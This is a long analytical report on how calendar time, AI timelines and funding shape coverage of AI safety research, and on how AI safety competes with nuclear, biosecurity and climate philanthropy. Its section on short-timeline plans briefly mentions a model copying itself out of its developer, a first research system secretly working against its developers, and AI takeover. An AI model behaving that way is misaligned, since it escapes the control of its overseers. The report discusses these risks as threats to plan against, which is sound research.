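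Researchers can test a new training method cheaply by prototyping it on a small model. There may be no cheap test for a programme to protect a company's models from theft, in which case the funder has to commit large sums early or leave the problem alone. Cheap tests can also reject good ideas, which may have happened to reinforcement learning in the April study. If the test in the example missed half of the approaches that work, the chance of success would fall from 27 to 15 per cent, and the funder would do better to back the favourite approach.

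## How time limits coverage

Some research consists of steps that each depend on the last, so it takes a minimum number of calendar years no matter how many teams a funder pays for. This minimum is called its serial research time. If very capable AI systems arrive before that time has passed, nobody will have found out whether the approach works.

### Work that more people can speed up

Soares explains the difference between parallel and serial research with a toy model in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of them come in five-year pieces that people can work on side by side, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces of 25 years each, and extra people can't shorten any of them. If AGI is 26 years away, the field has just enough time. If something brings AGI forward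 by two years, the field fails, even if the same thing also completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

His clearest example of parallel work is studying an AI system's mind, once one exists. With good enough tools, many researchers could divide the job. His example of serial work is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. He doubts that anyone could produce something like Einstein's general relativity without going away for several years to rebuild the underlying ideas. A field may have to train a generation in a slightly wrong framework before someone both skilled and young enough sees how to replace it. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five years of intense effort won't be enough.

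Soares uses the model to argue against people who defend research that makes AI more capable by saying that it helps alignment even more. In his view, such research mostly adds parallel work and reduces the serial time available, which is the bottleneck.

One commenter replied that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineering can go much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. Another answered that alignment is not yet a well-defined engineering problem, and that many engineers could help once somebody had worked out how to do it in principle. A third thought that a rough craft of alignment might be good enough for the next generation of systems, which could then help align their successors. If so, the theory Soares is waiting for may be unnecessary.

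A single agenda can include both work that must be done in sequence and work that many people can do at once. Learning how to interpret today's language models may take a series of discoveries that each depend on the last, but once a tool works, hundreds of people can apply it to different models. The number of people on an agenda therefore doesn't show whether adding more would help.

### An invented deadline

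A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how much calendar time matters. Call the moment when a safety method has to be ready the deadline, and suppose the chance that it lies more than t years away is

2^(−t/4)

This gives a 50 per cent chance that the deadline falls within four years. The table shows the chance that a programme started today finishes in time, by programme length.

| Length of programme | No delay | Deadline moved back 18 months | Deadline moved back ten years |
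|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 71% | 92% | 100% |
| 6 years | 35% | 46% | 100% |
| 12 years | 13% | 16% | 71% |
| 25 years | 1% | 2% | 7% |

If the six-year programme is entirely serial, adding teams doesn't change its 35 per cent chance of finishing in time, but pushing the deadline back 18 months raises it to 46 per cent. If half of the six years is work that teams can split equally, a second team shortens the programme to four and a half years, which also gives a 46 per cent chance. Even an unlimited number of teams couldn't raise the chance above 59 per cent, because three years of serial work would remain.

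Without a delay, the two-year programme is twice as likely to finish as the six-year one. For a funder who can afford only one, the longer programme is the better choice only if its success would be worth more than twice as much. An 18-month delay raises both chances by the same proportion, about 30 per cent, so it doesn't change which programme is better. The delay can still widen coverage, because some programmes that weren't worth their cost at the old odds will be worth it at the new ones.

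### When to do which kind of work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, written in 2014 for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord considered the same problem for someone with decades to plan. He asked when an hour of work on preventing human extinction or a similar disaster does the most good.

One reason to wait is that people foresee the distant future poorly, so someone who works on a distant danger may choose the wrong danger or the wrong solution, or do something that others would have done anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done when he wrote had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

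Other considerations favour an early start. Changes of direction and lasting improvements in people's skills do more good the sooner they happen. An hour spent early on bringing people into a field might produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some research has serial depth, meaning that each stage must be finished before the next can start. Ord was least sure about this last factor. The examples he knew from business needed a head start of only a couple of years, far less than the 25 in Soares's model.

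In "The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk", Toby Ord concluded that people should concentrate at first on choosing directions, building skills and recruiting, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He was writing when a survey of experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, and the argument for waiting weakens as human-level AI gets closer. He also made an exception for early research that shows which problems deserve attention. That exception would cover a quick test of a neglected approach, because its result can redirect years of later work, but not ten years spent perfecting one method.

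### Problems of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows whether a given safety approach needs ten person-years of work or ten thousand. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who worked with Ord, proposed a way to reason about problems like this. He assumes that a problem has some fixed difficulty D, and that people solve it once they have spent D resources on it and not before. If they have no idea even of the order of magnitude, they can treat every doubling between a minimum x and a maximum y as equally likely to contain D. The chance of success by the time they have spent z is then

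ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose a hypothetical problem needs between 10 and 10,240 person-years. That range covers ten doublings, so each adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. The first doubling takes 10 person-years and the last takes 5,120. If researchers have spent 640 person-years without success, four doublings remain, and the next has a one in four chance of being enough.

The model gives a reason to start on untouched approaches, where a small amount of work adds as much chance of success as a huge amount elsewhere. It doesn't suit every problem. For example, a project that includes a long routine task of known size can't succeed until someone has done that task. The formula also includes resources but not time, so a thousand people working for one year have the same chance as twenty working for fifty. It therefore overstates what a late increase in funding could do for serial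 research.

### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

In Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the same idea helps to compare safety work for a world where AI comes soon, meaning within 20 years, with work for a world where it comes 20 to 70 years from now. The relative value of an extra unit of work on the "soon" problem is

(p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

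Here p is the probability of facing each problem, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total amount of work the problem will receive before someone needs the answer. The last ratio is inverted because work has diminishing returns. If the later problem will get ten times as much work, an extra hour on it achieves a tenth as much.

The median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is about 3.3, so work on the "soon" problem was worth roughly three times as much, even though early arrival seemed much less likely.

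A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1 per cent increase now is still a 1 per cent increase decades later. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much as the earlier one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

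Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models and warned that one person's estimates could reverse another's conclusion. Replacing 10 with 1.4, the lowest estimate of the last ratio in the first model, would turn the threefold advantage of "soon" into a twofold disadvantage. The most dated figure is probably 0.22, because "soon" meant before about 2035 and several prominent forecasters now expect very capable AI by then. If the two periods were equally likely and nothing else changed, the first model would favour "soon" by 15 to 1 and the second by 3 to 1. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later modelling paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, also concludes that funders should probably be spending more now.

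### How soon the deadline might come

Timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will reach a stated level of capability. In March 2026, Ord collected several in *Broad Timelines*, and they span about 15 years. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil co-founded the research group Epoch AI.

| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Median year |
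|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

The forecasts concern different events, so some of the disagreement is about definitions. The medians also don't show how unsure each person is. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely single year, but gives only a 27 per cent chance that such a system will exist by then and a 10 per cent chance that it is more than 25 years away. Ord's 80 per cent interval runs from three years to a hundred. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he still thought transformative AI was likely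 to be a decade away.

Ord argues that everyone should have a similarly broad distribution, because well-informed people disagree and nobody has enough evidence to show who is right. Breadth matters most for long programmes. In March, Kokotajlo's median was about four years away, like that of the invented deadline, but the invented curve gives only a 1 per cent chance that the deadline is more than 25 years away. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a 25-year programme is roughly eight times as likely to finish as the table suggests.

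Which approaches are worth starting depends on which timelines a person takes seriously. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares scenarios in which AI systems take over all AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, a current leading company probably builds the system that does this, using something close to current methods. Plans that use existing techniques are most valuable in that case, and researchers can test them on models much like that system. By 2045, the leading companies, the leading country and the design of AI systems may all have changed. A tool built around the internal structure of today's language models could be useless by then, but a theory of how goals form in any learning system might still apply.

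Forethought also estimates that direct research and funding both do the most to reduce the risk of AI takeover if the critical period is two to ten years away, with research more useful towards the early end of that range and funding towards the later end. Experienced researchers can start today, but if AI arrives in 2027, no amount of funding will leave enough time to train new people or set up large projects.

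### Plans for short timelines

Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, imagines a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will follow any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. He assumes no breakthroughs in interpretability or scalable oversight, no major change in how companies build models, and no important treaties. He expects researchers in this scenario to have somewhat better versions of current tools.

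He sets two minimum goals based on those assumptions. The company must protect its model from theft, including attempts by the model to copy itself elsewhere. The first AI system that greatly speeds up safety research must not be secretly working against its developers, or at least must not succeed. Most of his plan consists of monitoring, testing, control and security, and it depends heavily on people still being able to read the reasoning that models write out before they act.

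The plan is deliberately narrow, and Hobbhahn admits it has almost no theoretical grounding. He says a better version would combine measures known to fail for different reasons, which is the kind of variety that matters for coverage. A commenter on the post pointed out that the plan assumes governments won't react in time. It therefore leaves out work that might make governments more likely to step in, or more useful if they did.

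In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) treats the available time as depending on political will. He describes five situations, from strong international cooperation to almost no effort.

| Plan | Who makes room for safety work | Time or resources available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, acting together | About ten years |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
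| C | The leading AI company, by using up its lead | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company that mostly doesn't care | Limited compute and little or no delay |
| E | Almost nobody | None, so the priority is to create political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are one person's estimates, but the difference in lead time would by itself greatly affect coverage. Under Plan A, researchers would have time to finish a six-year theoretical programme even if they started it after governments agreed to slow down. Under Plan C, they would have to rely on methods that were nearly ready when the company's lead began. He recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, where much depends on what people inside the companies do.

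If most of the field follows that advice, it will have the right methods for a crisis that comes within a few years, but few methods for anything else. Such plans also favour problems that developers can already see, because there is no time to discover new ones.

### Long-run theory as a hedge

An approach that needs five or more years can be worth pursuing even for someone who takes short timelines seriously. Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have without that risk. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they account for the chance that transformative AI arrives first. He suspects that people who work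 on AI risk underrate such projects.

The calculation depends heavily on the forecast. Under the invented curve, a five-year project would keep only 42 per cent of its value. Ord also points out that safety research is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which strengthens the case for work that produces results soon. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that work on short timelines has advantages, such as being more concrete, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio of approaches.

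*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir Nesov, 2025) makes a different argument, which doesn't depend on long timelines. It argues that people can hand an unfinished agenda to AI systems once they are capable of research. Even a hopelessly incomplete theory would give those systems something definite to work on. Without it, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about which directions to pursue.

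This argument seems right for agendas that nobody has written down, since a few months of work could turn a vague idea into one that somebody else can continue. It is a less convincing reason to spend years on a theory. That time could instead go to improving methods for the systems that will do the handing over, and if those systems are untrustworthy, they may misuse the theory anyway. As a hedge, the first clear statement of an agenda is probably worth much more than the fifth year of work on it.

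Soares favours theoretical research on agency and goals for another reason. He sees it as the serial part of the problem, but he is pessimistic about its chances and doesn't want everyone to do it. His argument supports having more theorists than the field has now, alongside people who prepare for an early deadline.

### Slowing development

More calendar time would help every serial programme, including those that nobody has thought of yet. Recent calls for slower development include "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter, and a September essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who asked for an extra year or two. In the invented example, one extra year would raise the six-year programme's chance from 35 to 42 per cent, and two would raise it to 50 per cent. Either extension would do almost nothing for a 25-year programme. A delay of that size therefore strengthens the case for medium-length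 research, such as carrying a promising method from small models to the most capable ones, more than the case for a new science of minds.

The benefit depends on who slows down. A company that stops alone gains time only until a rival catches up, which Greenblatt estimates might take two to nine months. A delay of years requires government action, and a delay of a decade requires several governments to act. Ord believes a ban on superintelligence or a treaty between the United States and China is possible. The AI Futures Project has published its own hopeful roadmap, also called Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes as a wish list, not a prediction.

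More time also has drawbacks. Forethought expects that a later date for advanced AI would give China and other authoritarian governments more influence over it, and would add years in which a pandemic or a war between great powers could happen first. But a slower transition would also give institutions longer to respond and make it harder for a few people to seize power. Forethought guesses that a future without AI takeover would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if full automation of AI research came in 2035 rather than 2027, and 55 to 90 per cent more valuable if it came in 2035 rather than 2045. These figures rest on political judgements that many people would dispute, but even on Forethought's assumptions an extra year or two looks worth having.

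When extra time comes may matter as much as how long it lasts. Researchers who test methods on real systems would benefit most from a pause just before AI becomes dangerous, when the most relevant models would be available to study. One commenter on Soares's post valued each doubling of the period between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching superintelligence at about 0.5 to 1 per cent of the whole future. Another thought there might be no such period, because developers could build a superintelligence before anyone understood it. For theorists who don't need new models, an extra year now is as useful as one later, and more certain.

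Safety research can shorten the time available. *Legible vs. illegible AI safety problems* distinguishes dangers that company leaders and governments can see from those they can't. Leaders probably won't release a system while a visible problem remains open, so solving it may bring the release forward and leave less time for the hidden ones. Visible problems are still worth solving, since companies might release the system anyway, but a field that works only on them could use up the time needed to solve the rest.

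### Letting AI systems do the research

If nobody can move the deadline, the remaining option is to do more research before it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives the basic reason to try: making superintelligence safe might take a lot of work, and people might need to do it quickly. Hobbhahn's plan relies on speeding up research in this way. He hopes that a company's first system able to replace a top researcher would do the equivalent of a hundred years of human safety research in less than a year.

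A thousand copies of such a system would not be enough, because copies, like extra teams, help only with work that can be done in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the same point about research that improves AI itself. If researchers get in one another's way or have to wait for earlier results, automation may accelerate research less than people expect, or not at all. But AI systems could also speed up research in other ways, for example if each copy quickly developed better judgement about which experiments to run and so needed fewer steps.

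Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a six-year serial programme consists of four years of thinking and two years of waiting for experiments. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person would finish it in 2.4 years, raising the programme's chance of meeting the deadline from 35 to 66 per cent. If the system arrives two years from now and nobody starts before then, the chance is 47 per cent. If people start today and spend those two years thinking, the chance is only 48 per cent, because the system would have done that thinking in about ten weeks. If they can spend the two years running the experiments instead, the chance is 66 per cent, but in a serial programme they often can't, because they first have to work out which experiments to run.

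The same systems would speed up research on making AI more capable, so the deadline would probably move closer too. The automated researchers in Anthropic's two studies worked on problems where results could be scored, which is rarely possible for theory. AI systems may therefore first speed up the research that was already easiest to divide among many people, while still leaving people to judge whether a new theory is right.

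## How other catastrophic risks compete for attention and funding

AI safety research competes for attention and money with work on other dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change. The competition may be weaker for attention than for money. Someone who starts to worry about AI may still worry about nuclear war as much as before, but money that a foundation spends on AI safety can't also fund work on nuclear war.

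### The finite pool of worry

In 2006 the psychologist Elke Weber argued that people have a finite pool of worry, so concern about one danger should fall when concern about another rises. She drew on work by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who had proposed that people have limited resources for coping with bad events. *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change* dates wider interest in the idea to the 2008 financial crisis. If the hypothesis is right, growing fear of pandemics or war could weaken public support for AI safety even if AI had become no less dangerous.

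Covid-19 was an unusually good test of whether a new worry displaces older ones, because a very large one arrived within weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents saw it as a bigger threat than Covid-19. The two surveys would have detected a lasting fall, but because they were 14 months apart, they could have missed a short dip in the first weeks of lockdown.

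People talked about climate change less in the first months of the covid pandemic. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 per cent of UK tweets in the year before March 2020 and in 0.064 per cent over the next six months. Tweets that mentioned "covid" made up only about 1.5 per cent of the total, far too few to halve climate's share just by adding to the number of tweets, so the fall seems to have come from people tweeting less about climate.

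*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured attention and worry separately in six metropolitan areas in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. The paper concludes that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

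*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence mixed and cites other studies in which worry about climate change did fall during armed conflicts. Wars and pandemics also differ from the risks that AI safety usually competes with. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, point out that war and climate change differ in how immediate, tangible and personal they are. For most people, nuclear war and an AI takeover are both remote, so they may compete with each other either more or less than they compete with an illness that is already filling hospitals.

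*Credible Threat* reports that people who felt more threatened by the coronavirus, or by climate change, were more likely to support government spending on research to reduce that risk, even after allowing for their politics and other views. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show what the same people would cut to pay for the research.

These studies are all about the general public, but a few dozen officials and advisers may decide what a government does about a rare catastrophe. Their time is limited, so a national security adviser who spends a week on a nuclear crisis has a week less for AI, even if the crisis doesn't make the adviser any less worried about AI.

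### Warnings of extinction and concern about present harms

The best experiments on whether warnings about AI crowd out other concerns address a dispute within AI policy. Some critics say that talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparable) distracts from harms that AI already causes. *Attention on existential risk from AI* lists algorithmic bias, job losses and environmental damage among the harms they have in mind.

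Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

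Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

| Effect of reading about existential risks | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant |
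| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant (Study 2) | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline (Study 2) | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and the significance labels account for that number. The headlines clearly made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms was the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of those harms, and this fall did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

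*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the result as support for a general claim that one worry about AI tends to reinforce another. The first study's rise in concern about immediate harms fits that claim, but the rise in the third study was smaller and could have been chance. A safer conclusion is that reading a few headlines doesn't make people care noticeably less about present harms. Years of news coverage might have a different effect. The main results also come from separate ratings, which let a participant score every danger highly, while someone dividing a research budget has to put some dangers ahead of others.

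These experiments compare two kinds of concern about AI, so they don't show whether fear of AI reduces concern about nuclear war or pandemics. Hoes and Gilardi could test this by showing people the same headlines and then asking them to split $100 million among research on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change.

### What donors spend on each risk

No single source counts spending on all four risks the same way. The climate estimate below comes from ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026). The nuclear total comes from *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question that cites the Peace and Security Funding Map database. The biosecurity figures are Coefficient Giving's own.

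| Risk | Philanthropic money | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | About $570m in 2025 | 13 funders, including grants for governance and policy, with some double counting |
| Biosecurity | $65m in 2025 and more than $150m by September 2026 | Commitments by Coefficient Giving alone |
| Nuclear risk | $27.2m in 2021 | All philanthropy recorded in the database |
| Climate change | $11.7bn to $18.4bn in 2024 | Foundations and individuals worldwide, for reducing emissions but not for adapting to warming |

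Climate change receives at least 20 times as much funding as AI safety, and AI safety receives about 20 times as much as nuclear risk did in 2021. These ratios are very rough because the years differ and the biosecurity row covers only one funder. A separate ClimateWorks article, *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*, gives a 2024 climate figure of $6 billion, which probably leaves out individual donors but is still about ten times the AI safety total.

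Counting government money would change the comparison most for nuclear weapons. The nine nuclear-armed states spent nearly $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, as reported in AFP's *Nuclear weapons spending hits record high* (2026). People who disagree about deterrence will disagree about whether this spending makes nuclear war more or less likely. Government spending to stop the spread of nuclear weapons is more comparable to philanthropy. In *Cutting Nuclear Nonproliferation Funding Will Undermine U.S. National Security*, Hinderstein (2025) objects to the US Congress's decision in March 2025 to move $185 million out of such work. That sum is nearly seven times what philanthropists gave to the whole nuclear field in 2021.

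### Nuclear philanthropy after the MacArthur Foundation

A small area of research can lose its main funder, as the nuclear field did. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation gave the field roughly $100 million between 2015 and 2020, which it estimated was about 45 per cent of all philanthropic funding for non-governmental groups working on nuclear issues. In 2021 it announced that it would leave. It made a last round of grants worth about $30 million over three years and closed the programme in 2024.

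The foundation's goal was to end the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that the board saw evidence of its grantees' impact in many areas but "no longer a line of sight" to that goal. Its decision to leave is therefore weak evidence about whether more modest nuclear work was succeeding. A funder that had aimed to set up reliable crisis hotlines between rival states might have chosen to stay after the same six years.

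Nuclear philanthropy was clearly in trouble before MacArthur announced that it would leave the field. In the forecasting question's figures, funding peaked at $83.7 million in 2018 and had fallen to $33.5 million by 2020, though some of that drop may reflect large multi-year grants that the database counts in a single year.

MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on interviews with 68 grantees, experts and funders to describe the final years of the foundation's Nuclear Challenges programme. Ten established organisations received about half of the $26 million the evaluators examined, as flexible support to help them survive. Nearly half of the ten found some replacement funding, though most still worried about keeping up their normal work. Five grantees shared $4.3 million to develop alternatives to prevailing ideas about deterrence.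 The evaluators noted that two years was too short for these grantees to produce much rigorous research.

Other donors have replaced only part of the money. In April 2025 a group of funders started a consortium with up to $10.2 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2025). Carnegie, now the largest philanthropic funder in the field, promised up to $4 million of it over two years. In January 2026 Carnegie awarded 20 grants, eight of which came from the consortium's first call for proposals (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2026).

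That call attracted nearly 500 applications, and the consortium funded 12 of them with $5.4 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the value of the proposals the funders considered promising at more than $68 million, so the grants covered about 8 per cent of that amount. "Promising" is a lower standard than "worth funding", and applicants have reason to ask for a lot. But even if only a quarter of the $68 million would have been well spent, the field could have used three times as much as it got.

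### How funders have shifted since 2025

Coefficient Giving expects to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as it did in 2024. Its biosecurity commitments grew fivefold over the same period, from $30 million to more than $150 million, with several months of 2026 remaining. It gives AI safety five to seven times as much as biosecurity, a ratio that has changed little. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment organisation, is about as much as it had committed to biosecurity in the year to September. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on control. That would have been enough to fund every promising proposal in the nuclear consortium's first round.

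Longview advises wealthy donors on several risks. It expects to direct far more money to AI safety in 2026 than in 2025. Its nuclear fund now focuses particularly on how AI could affect nuclear weapons, such as through AI-enabled targeting.

Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are entrepreneurs, runs a fund for all global catastrophic risks. The charity's *2025 Impact Report* lists ten grants worth $1.68 million. Three, worth $690,000, were mainly about nuclear weapons. The other seven, worth $990,000, concerned AI, although several dealt with its connection to biological weapons or arms control. The fund took in $8.25 million that year, three-quarters of everything it had ever received, and planned to spend most of it in 2026. The split between risks could therefore be quite different by the end of 2026.

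80,000 Hours influences where people work rather than where money goes. In 2025 it announced that it would focus new work on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, while keeping its existing advice on other problems online. That could matter as much as a large grant, because some of its readers might otherwise have gone into biosecurity or nuclear policy.

### Arguments about how to divide the money

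The usual way to compare risks is by importance, tractability and neglectedness. If every doubling of spending on a problem solves the same share of it, the share that an extra dollar solves is inversely proportional to what others already spend. With $570 million going to AI safety and $27 million to nuclear risk, an extra dollar does more good in AI safety only if the product of AI's importance and tractability is more than about 21 times that of nuclear risk.

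The result depends heavily on whose spending is counted. The US nonproliferation work that Hinderstein describes must have had at least $185 million, because Congress moved that much out of it. Adding this sum to the nuclear total cuts the required factor from 21 to less than 3. Adding what AI companies spend on their own safety teams would raise it again, by an amount nobody outside the companies knows. The choice of budgets can therefore produce either answer, so anyone making this comparison should say which ones they included.

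A second approach, called worldview diversification, is to spread money across worldviews, which are sets of debatable beliefs that each favour one kind of giving. One example is the belief that preventing human extinction matters far more than anything else. In a newsletter for Coefficient Giving, Klemin lists worldview diversification among the concepts essential to its grantmaking. On this view, a large funder who can't tell which worldview is right should give each a share, partly because the first few million dollars spent on any cause usually achieve the most.

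Diversification can split money very differently from adding up expected benefits. Suppose a funder gives 10 per cent credence to a worldview that puts extinction risk first and 90 per cent to one that puts present-day poverty first, and that returns diminish as in the nuclear example. Extinction risk gets 10 per cent of the money if the funder divides it by credence, but 92 per cent if the funder puts both worldviews on one scale and the stakes are 100 times as large under the first. Diversification protects the poverty budget only because the funder does not let the larger claimed stakes decide the split.

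Dividing funding among worldviews gives much less protection to nuclear work, because someone who puts extinction risk first could reasonably choose AI, pandemics or nuclear war. All three may therefore have to compete for the same worldview's share. Founders Pledge recommends what it calls robust diversification, and its catastrophic risk fund applies something like this principle by supporting projects on several risks.

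Coefficient Giving's main argument for funding work on AI is urgency. Many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and organisations need time to hire people and make plans, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking also cites rapid progress in capabilities and the revenue of leading AI companies as reasons to expect transformative AI sooner, but acknowledges uncertainty and says most of the work is worth doing even if it takes longer to arrive.

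The urgency of AI risk is a good reason to spend AI money quickly, but a weaker reason to take money from work on other risks, because those dangers already exist. AFP reports that the number of nuclear warheads available for use rose to 9,745 at the start of 2026, even though the total number fell. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, has expired, and Longview notes that nobody is negotiating a successor.

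Short AI timelines do weaken the case for slow work on nuclear risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year and that AI will transform the world in five years. A crisis hotline that takes a year to set up and then cuts the annual risk by a tenth would prevent about 0.4 percentage points of risk over the five years, while a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would prevent none. A donor convinced by the urgency argument could therefore keep funding nuclear work but choose projects that take effect sooner.

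People who favour nuclear and biological work reply that these risks are now more neglected. The case is strong for nuclear philanthropy, where the main funder has left and the consortium turned away most of the proposals it found promising. Founders Pledge argues that donors have severely neglected what it calls "right of boom" work, or efforts to stop a nuclear war from escalating after the first weapon goes off. Its largest grant of 2025, for $400,000, went to a project on how such a war might end. The case is weaker for biosecurity, at least among private donors, because Coefficient Giving has increased its spending there nearly as fast as its spending on AI.

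The fields also differ in what an extra dollar could achieve. In the nuclear field, good proposals seem to lack funding. Coefficient Giving says that its own impact is limited mainly by staff time, and that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. A donor without expertise might therefore do more for nuclear risk, while a talented organiser might do more in AI safety or biosecurity.

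### Whether the pot is fixed

Donors don't seem to have a fixed sum for catastrophic risks, so an extra dollar for AI safety doesn't have to come from biosecurity or nuclear work. Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by more than half in 2025, and in 2026 it is expanding its grants for global health and farm animal welfare as well as for AI and biosecurity. The causes may still compete, since biosecurity funding might have grown even faster if AI had not seemed so urgent.

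New donors increase the total funding available. Manifund reports that the OpenAI Foundation plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and expects about a quarter of it to go to AI safety. That money comes from AI and probably would not have gone to nuclear researchers otherwise. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a further increase in donations to the fields where it works, but doesn't know how large it will be or when it will come.

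The decline in nuclear philanthropy is poor evidence that AI drew the money away, because the steepest fall came before the recent boom in AI safety funding and the reason MacArthur gave for leaving had nothing to do with AI. Broader interest in catastrophic risk may even have helped nuclear funding, since Longview and Founders Pledge, which also fund work on AI, were among the consortium's first members.

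This help may still change what nuclear researchers study. Carnegie's January grants include $400,000 for a programme to close the knowledge gap between nuclear policy and AI, and the consortium chose a project that will use AI agents to simulate how a conflict escalates. A researcher who wants to work on an older problem, such as accounting for plutonium, might now find it harder to interest a donor, even if total funding stays the same.

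Some work reduces both AI risk and biological risk. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team issued a call for proposals in 2026 partly because AI could make it easier for people to develop biological weapons, according to *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*. Tests of whether a model would help someone build such a weapon also ranked second for promise in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's survey of AI safety experts. Money for these tests could be counted in both fields' totals, which would make each field look better funded than it is. AI and biosecurity funders could also each leave the subject to the other. Founders Pledge says it covers all hazards in order to find projects that fall between narrower funds.

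Experienced people are harder to add than money. When a virologist moves from pandemic preparedness to testing AI models, training a replacement takes years. Even if donors give more to every risk, competition for people could grow worse.

### Which research loses first when budgets shrink

If another risk did draw money away from AI safety, coverage would depend on which projects funders cut. Kitcher's model of two competing methods suggests that the less favoured approach would lose a larger share of its people, even if everyone made the best choice. With the same invented numbers as before, if the field shrank from 100 people to 20, the better method should go from 55 people to 15 (a 73 per cent loss) and the other from 45 to 5 (an 89 per cent loss).

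MacArthur's evaluators report that a few grantees in the nuclear field saw women and people of colour who had recently joined leave first, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The evaluators also found that the same people had led the field for decades and that newcomers struggled to get established. A few grantees' impressions can't show how common these departures were. But newcomers from different backgrounds are among the people most likely to bring approaches that existing experts haven't considered, so losing them could disproportionately narrow the range of ideas.

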